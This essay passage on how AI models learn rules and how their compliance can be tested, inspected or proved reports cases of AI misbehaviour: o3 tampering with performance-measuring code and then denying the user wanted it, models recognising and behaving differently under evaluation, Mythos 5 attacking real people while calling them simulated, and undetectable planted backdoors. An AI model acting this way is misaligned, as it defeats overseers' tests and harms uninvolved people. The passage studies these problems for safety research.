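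*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, applied the idea to character. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how much of the training text described AI systems behaving well or badly. On questions about what an AI would do, adding documents about well-behaved systems cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Choosing an option in a written question is very different from acting well on a real task, and these models are small. Even so, a description of conduct clearly can change a model's conduct without any demonstration.

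### Values and reasons in the Model Spec

OpenAI's main specification is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm safety boundaries and an order of priority for conflicting instructions.

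OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the updated Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the spec's principles.

A model might follow a rule better in unfamiliar cases if it also learned the reason for the rule. For example, a hospital's rule might be "Never give out a patient's address." The rule doesn't mention directions, but someone who knows that it exists to stop strangers from finding patients can see that giving a stranger directions to a patient's house would also be wrong. The same reason can also suggest exceptions. If an ambulance crew needs the address, keeping it secret no longer protects the patient. A model that acts on reasons could therefore break the rule as written while doing what the hospital wanted, and a tester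 would have to decide whether compliance means following the rule's wording or its purpose.

Examples can give the right answers without conveying the reason for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers. If a request is harmful, dishonest and illegal, refusing it fits three different rules, and a model trained on that case may learn any of them. This is a practical form of Quine's problem of rival grammars. An example with a request that is harmful but legal and honest would make the reason for refusing clearer.

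### Rules learned from examples alone

A model can sometimes state a rule it learned from training data that never stated the rule. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which the chosen option was always the riskier one. The training data never described this pattern. When later asked to sum up its attitude to risk in a word, the model gave answers such as "bold", while a version trained on the safer options gave answers such as "cautious". Across many trained versions, those that took more risks rated themselves as more risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure.

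Later in 2025, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues offered a simpler explanation than self-examination for these models' accurate self-descriptions. They found that this kind of training often amounts to adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, whatever the input. A constant push towards the idea of risk would make the model choose gambles and make it more likely to describe itself as "bold". They produced both effects by training only such a vector. On this account, the self-description is accurate because it has the same cause as the behaviour.

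Training on a narrow set of examples can also change behaviour well outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and others trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

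In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. A model trained on this version did not become hostile. Both models had learned to output the same code, but a rule like "harm the user" fits only the original training examples, while "give people what they ask for" fits only the control examples.

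Researchers soon found internal directions that contribute to the misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training and found that several features had become more active. Weakening the most important one, which responds to morally dubious characters in ordinary text, made misaligned answers rarer. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a "misalignment direction" from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Removing this direction from versions fine-tuned on different harmful data also greatly reduced their misaligned answers.

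There is good evidence that the broad change has a shared cause in Davies's sense. Removing one direction reduces bad answers on many unrelated subjects, which would not happen if training had installed a separate bad answer for each, as in a patchwork. The edits to the Eiffel Tower's location lacked this kind of removal test. But Budding expects a common factor to take part in all the transitions of one type and no others, and these directions don't fully meet that condition. Soligo and colleagues studied a version of Qwen with only nine small trained components and found that six contributed to general misalignment and two contributed only to misalignment in the subject of the training data. So the narrow behaviour had a cause of its own besides the shared one. A vector that pushes every answer the same way also produces only a crude sort of rule-following, because it contains no test for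 when the rule applies.

The shared cause was a feature for dubious characters that the model already had, presumably learned from text about them. The training made this feature more active, but the feature wasn't a copy of any rule the researchers had in mind. Training a model on examples of discretion about patients' addresses may likewise strengthen a character the model has already learned from text, which might be a conscientious nurse or an unhelpful receptionist.

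### Reciting, representing and obeying

A language model can add correctly and then describe a method it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, another uses the 6 and the 9 to find that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

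Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of adding without writing anything down. If so, the two abilities came from different training pressures, and nothing forced the description to match the method. In the risk experiments, by contrast, the same training seems to have produced both the choices and the description. Self-reports may therefore be more reliable about a general tendency than about the steps of a calculation, though two cases are weak evidence.

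Conversely, a model sometimes states the right rule but breaks it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether the user wanted it to cheat in this way, it said no all ten times.

| Case | States the rule? | Encodes it? | Obeys it? |
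|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and its safety policy | Yes, in its reasoning | Yes, it recalls the content | Mostly |
| GPT-4o trained on risky choices | Yes, in a word or two | Probably, as a constant push | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku adding | States a different method | Yes, in two paths | Yes |
| Opus 4.5 and the recovered text | Yes, at length | Yes, as text | The recovery doesn't test this |
| GPT-OSS-20B and implied constraints | Not tested | Probably | Often not |
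| Models that are cautious by habit | When prompted | Not tested | Yes, but also where no rule applies |
| o3 cheating on tasks | Yes, when asked | Not tested | No |

What a model says, what it represents internally and how it behaves are not reliable guides to one another. Asking o3 about the user's wishes would have given a misleadingly good impression of its conduct. Asking Haiku how it adds would have led an inspector to look for the wrong mechanism, carrying the 1. A probe on GPT-OSS-20B would have wrongly suggested that the model takes hidden constraints into account in its behavior.

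The third column also mixes two kinds of evidence. For Haiku, Anthropic tested the two paths by intervening on them. For o1, policy content appears in its written reasoning, which shows that the model can retrieve the policy but not how much its answer depends on it. Researchers could run the missing experiment on a single model that has memorized its policy. They would change one clause of the recalled text in one run, remove the text in another, and compare both answers with the original. If the answer followed the altered clause, the model would be using the recalled text. If the answer stayed the same in both runs, it would not depend on that text, and the researchers would have to look for the rule in the weights.

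## What tests, inspection and proof can establish about compliance

Even if researchers found where a model stores its policy, the hospital would still have to decide whether to trust the software with next year's questions. It can test the software, inspect it, or try to prove something about it.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose the software leaks an address on a fraction *p* of questions, and one question's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of *N* passes in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A tester who has seen *N* passes can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a record very unlikely. By the usual 95% standard, the upper bound on *p* is the value that gives a clean record only a 5% chance:

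$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 3,000 passes the bound is 0.1%, so software with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than one time in twenty.

The tester doesn't need to know how the software works, and the bound is the same for the rule-reader, the switch and the patchwork. But it falls slowly as tests are added. If the public asks a million questions a year, a rate of 0.1% still allows a thousand leaks, and getting the bound down to one in a million takes three million passes. The bound for a particular kind of question also depends on how many tests were of that kind. If only 1% of the 3,000 questions asked for an address, only 30 tests were relevant, and the bound on leaks among address requests is about 10%.

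All this assumes that later questions come from the same population as the tests. Someone determined to find Mrs Hale will keep rewording the question until something works, and no random sample imitates that. The taxi networks that failed on detours broke the assumption in another way, because the detours took them outside their training data. Recent language models may also respond to the fact that they are being tested.

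### Models that recognise tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Drawing on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of the episodes of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news account of the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

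A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. But if the suspicion did change its conduct, only the 120 passes in which it suspected nothing would count out of 3,000, and the figure would be 3/120, or 2.5%. Calculating even that figure requires knowing which 120 they were. The obvious place to look is the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. A model with this ability can presumably also recognise a test without writing that down.

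Anthropic has therefore looked at the activations too. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge then scores how far the internal readouts connect awareness of the test to something the model did. The readouts connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

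The evidence on that is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI agents behave when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling the models that the task was a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose made a large difference. Telling them a false purpose shifted the results just as clearly in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

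Another LessWrong post, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), reports that a model cheated less when told about a test. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so, but in 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version (57% to 53%). In the post, peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. The result may also fit what Hsu and Arnesen found, since the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

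More testing doesn't correct this kind of error. Ten thousand runs with the extra line would give a precise estimate of about 7%, but the rate without the line would still be 34%.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. This seems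 right, because a model that justifies bad behaviour on poor grounds in a test can do the same outside one.

### METR's review of a safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines many kinds of evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of its claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and is still unknown to the company. Four lines of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

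Combining these signs into a judgement of "very unlikely" is reasonable if their errors are independent. Two such signs that each mislead one time in five would both mislead only one time in 25. But a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could distort both the current results and the favourable experience with its predecessors. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

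METR, the evaluation organisation, published its assessment of this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

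The reviewers' assessment was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. The reviewers agreed because the model's capabilities were limited, and this reason matters more than their agreement because it will stop applying as models improve. It also doesn't support any claim about compliance, since a program too weak to do serious damage may still break its rules.

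### What finding a mechanism adds

An ordinary test records only a pass or a fail. An inspector who has found the hospital software's switch, and has shown by disabling it that the refusals depend on it, can also see how close each pass was. Suppose the switch triggers a refusal when its activation exceeds 5. Plain requests for an address produce about 9, and the question about the bus to Mrs Hale's house produces 5.2. The software passes on both, but the narrow margin on the second is a good reason to try a few hundred more questions about directions.

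Inspection can also help when a model detects that it is being tested. If a direction in the activations encodes "this is a test", researchers can suppress it and run the tests again. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misaligned behaviour became moderately more common in some tests. Ordinary testing can't provide this comparison because the tester can't switch off the model's test detection. The reliability of the comparison depends on how well the suppression works.

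These advantages apply to mechanisms that someone has found. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear that present methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. Detection is also limited in principle, because cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant behaviour in certain networks without leaving any feasible way to detect it.

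### Can anyone explain a terabyte of weights?

A more general objection is that large models have no explanation short enough to be useful. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a kilobyte captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly said in 2018 that recognising pedestrians would have been solved ages ago if there were simple rules for it. Any explanation short enough to be useful must therefore leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

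This claim is very likely correct for the whole of a model's behaviour, given the Kolmogorov bound, because a program that contains as much knowledge as a language model is unlikely to be short. However, the size of a model's file is a poor guide to the length of the shortest equivalent program, because networks often need more weights to learn a task than to perform it. The network that added modulo 113 had more than 200,000 weights, but the rule it computed fits on one line.

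An inspector concerned with one rule also doesn't need a complete description of the software. "No question makes this software print an address" is a short sentence however large the software is, although its justification may have to be long. The point about unusual cases matters most for that justification, because a rule containing "never" covers every one of them.

The commentary also cites the field's past results. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer, but the highlights hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline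 at detecting harmful intent. AI Frontiers concludes that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". That is too strong, given the circles in the modular-addition network and the direction whose removal made misaligned answers rarer across many subjects, but it is fair to warn that early results in this field have often proved weaker than they first seemed.

AI Frontiers recommends starting with patterns of activity across many units, and measuring and adjusting a model's compliance at that level. This still involves looking inside the model, and an inspector who checks whether one direction controls refusal is already doing roughly this. The disagreement is mostly over whether it is worth going on to break the pattern into its parts, and the need for a guarantee about rare cases may be a reason to do so.

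### Proving a limit without finding a rule

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including the unusual ones, and it doesn't require the network to represent the rule. Take a tiny network that sets the power of a greenhouse heater from two sensor readings, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and adds their activations to get the power in kilowatts:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x + y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x - y), \qquad \text{power} = h_1 + h_2$$

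The specification is that the power never exceeds 3.5 kilowatts. Since 2*x* + *y* is at most 3 and *x* − *y* is at most 1, the power is at most 4 kilowatts. This bound is correct but too high to prove that the specification holds. It is loose because the first unit reaches 3 only when *y* is 1, and the second reaches 1 only when *y* is 0.

Splitting the range removes enough of the slack:

| Range of *y* | Most *h*<sub>1</sub> can be | Most *h*<sub>2</sub> can be | Most the power can be |
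|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

That is a complete proof of compliance for infinitely many possible readings, and a computer can produce such proofs for networks with many more units. The number 3.5 occurs nowhere in the network, and no unit checks the power against a limit. The network has no representation of the rule, even a tacit one, but it can't break the rule.

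Splitting the problem according to whether the second unit is on gives the exact maximum. When it is on, the power is (2*x* + *y*) + (*x* − *y*) = 3*x*. When it is off, the power is 2*x* + *y*. Both are at most 3. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so three hundred of them could produce 2<sup>300</sup>, which is also the number of scores Bayle's animal might have to sing.

Cleverer methods avoid most of these cases in practice, but they probably can't always do so. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether any input breaks a given property is *NP-complete* for networks of this common kind. A violation is easy to check once found, but a method that could always quickly find one or rule one out would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

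One can see why by building a logic puzzle into a network. Represent "A is true" by an input *a* = 1 and "A is false" by *a* = 0. The condition "A or B or C" then becomes

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - a - b - c)$$

which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. For "not A", use 1 − *a* in place of *a*. A network that adds up *m* such conditions outputs *m* exactly when all of them hold. To stop it from cheating with fractions, the network also subtracts *a* − max(0, 2*a* − 1) for each input, which is zero only when *a* is 0 or 1. Proving that the output always stays below *m* now amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution, and no known method does that quickly for every puzzle.

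This is the worst case, and many useful networks are easier. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 hidden units that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the networks don't indicate that the way is clear when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. They also found an input that violated a different property. Later tools handle much larger networks but usually prove narrower claims, such as that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label.

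### Understanding as a way to shorten proofs

The simplest way to prove something about a network with finitely many inputs is to test it on every input. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that receive a short list of numbers and have to output the largest. A computer can easily check all 16,777,216 lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but no computer can check all 2<sup>120</sup> lists of 20 such numbers.

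Researchers knew roughly how these networks find the largest number in a list. An attention head draws most on the largest number and copies whatever it draws on. A proof can therefore skip most of the lists and check only that larger numbers always attract enough extra attention, and that the other numbers' influence on the output can't outweigh the right answer. Both checks involve only a few numbers at a time, so as lists get longer, the number of cases grows far more slowly than the number of possible lists. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, such as "right on at least 90% of lists".

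Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies along these lines and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and strategies based on a more accurate account of it gave better guarantees. This also offers a way to grade an explanation, since one that is correct and covers what matters should shorten a proof without making the bound much weaker.

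They also found an obstacle in the weights, which contain many small irregularities that aren't part of any mechanism anyone can describe. If 100 of these can each shift a result by 0.01, they will typically shift it by about 0.1 in total because most of them cancel. But a proof that doesn't examine them one by one has to allow for a shift of 1. These allowances, which quantify the loss of detail that AI Frontiers worried about, grow from one step of the network to the next and can make the guarantee useless even when the explanation is right.

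Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that combine two shuffles of five objects. Earlier explanations of these networks had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee. A fuller explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every pair of shuffles and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied networks that do modular addition, in which the hard part to summarise is a layer of several hundred units. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each unit, and used this to bound its output without checking every pair of inputs.

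A threefold saving on a task with 14,400 pairs falls far short of a guarantee about a language model. In 2022, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed giving up some certainty in return for scale. They would treat small errors as independent unless someone finds a reason they aren't, which would give 0.1 instead of 1 in the example above. The result is an estimate that later evidence can overturn, so it would not rule out a rare failure that someone had deliberately arranged.

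A proof of compliance needs an exact specification, and a hospital's rule "Never give out a patient's address" is not exact. The hospital could instead prove that a much simpler program, placed between the model and the public, deletes any text matching an entry in its list of addresses. Such a program is short enough to verify completely, and the guarantee would hold whatever the model contained. However, it would cover addresses only as they are written in the list, so the program would let through a reply that told a stranger which bus to take to a patient's house and where to get off.
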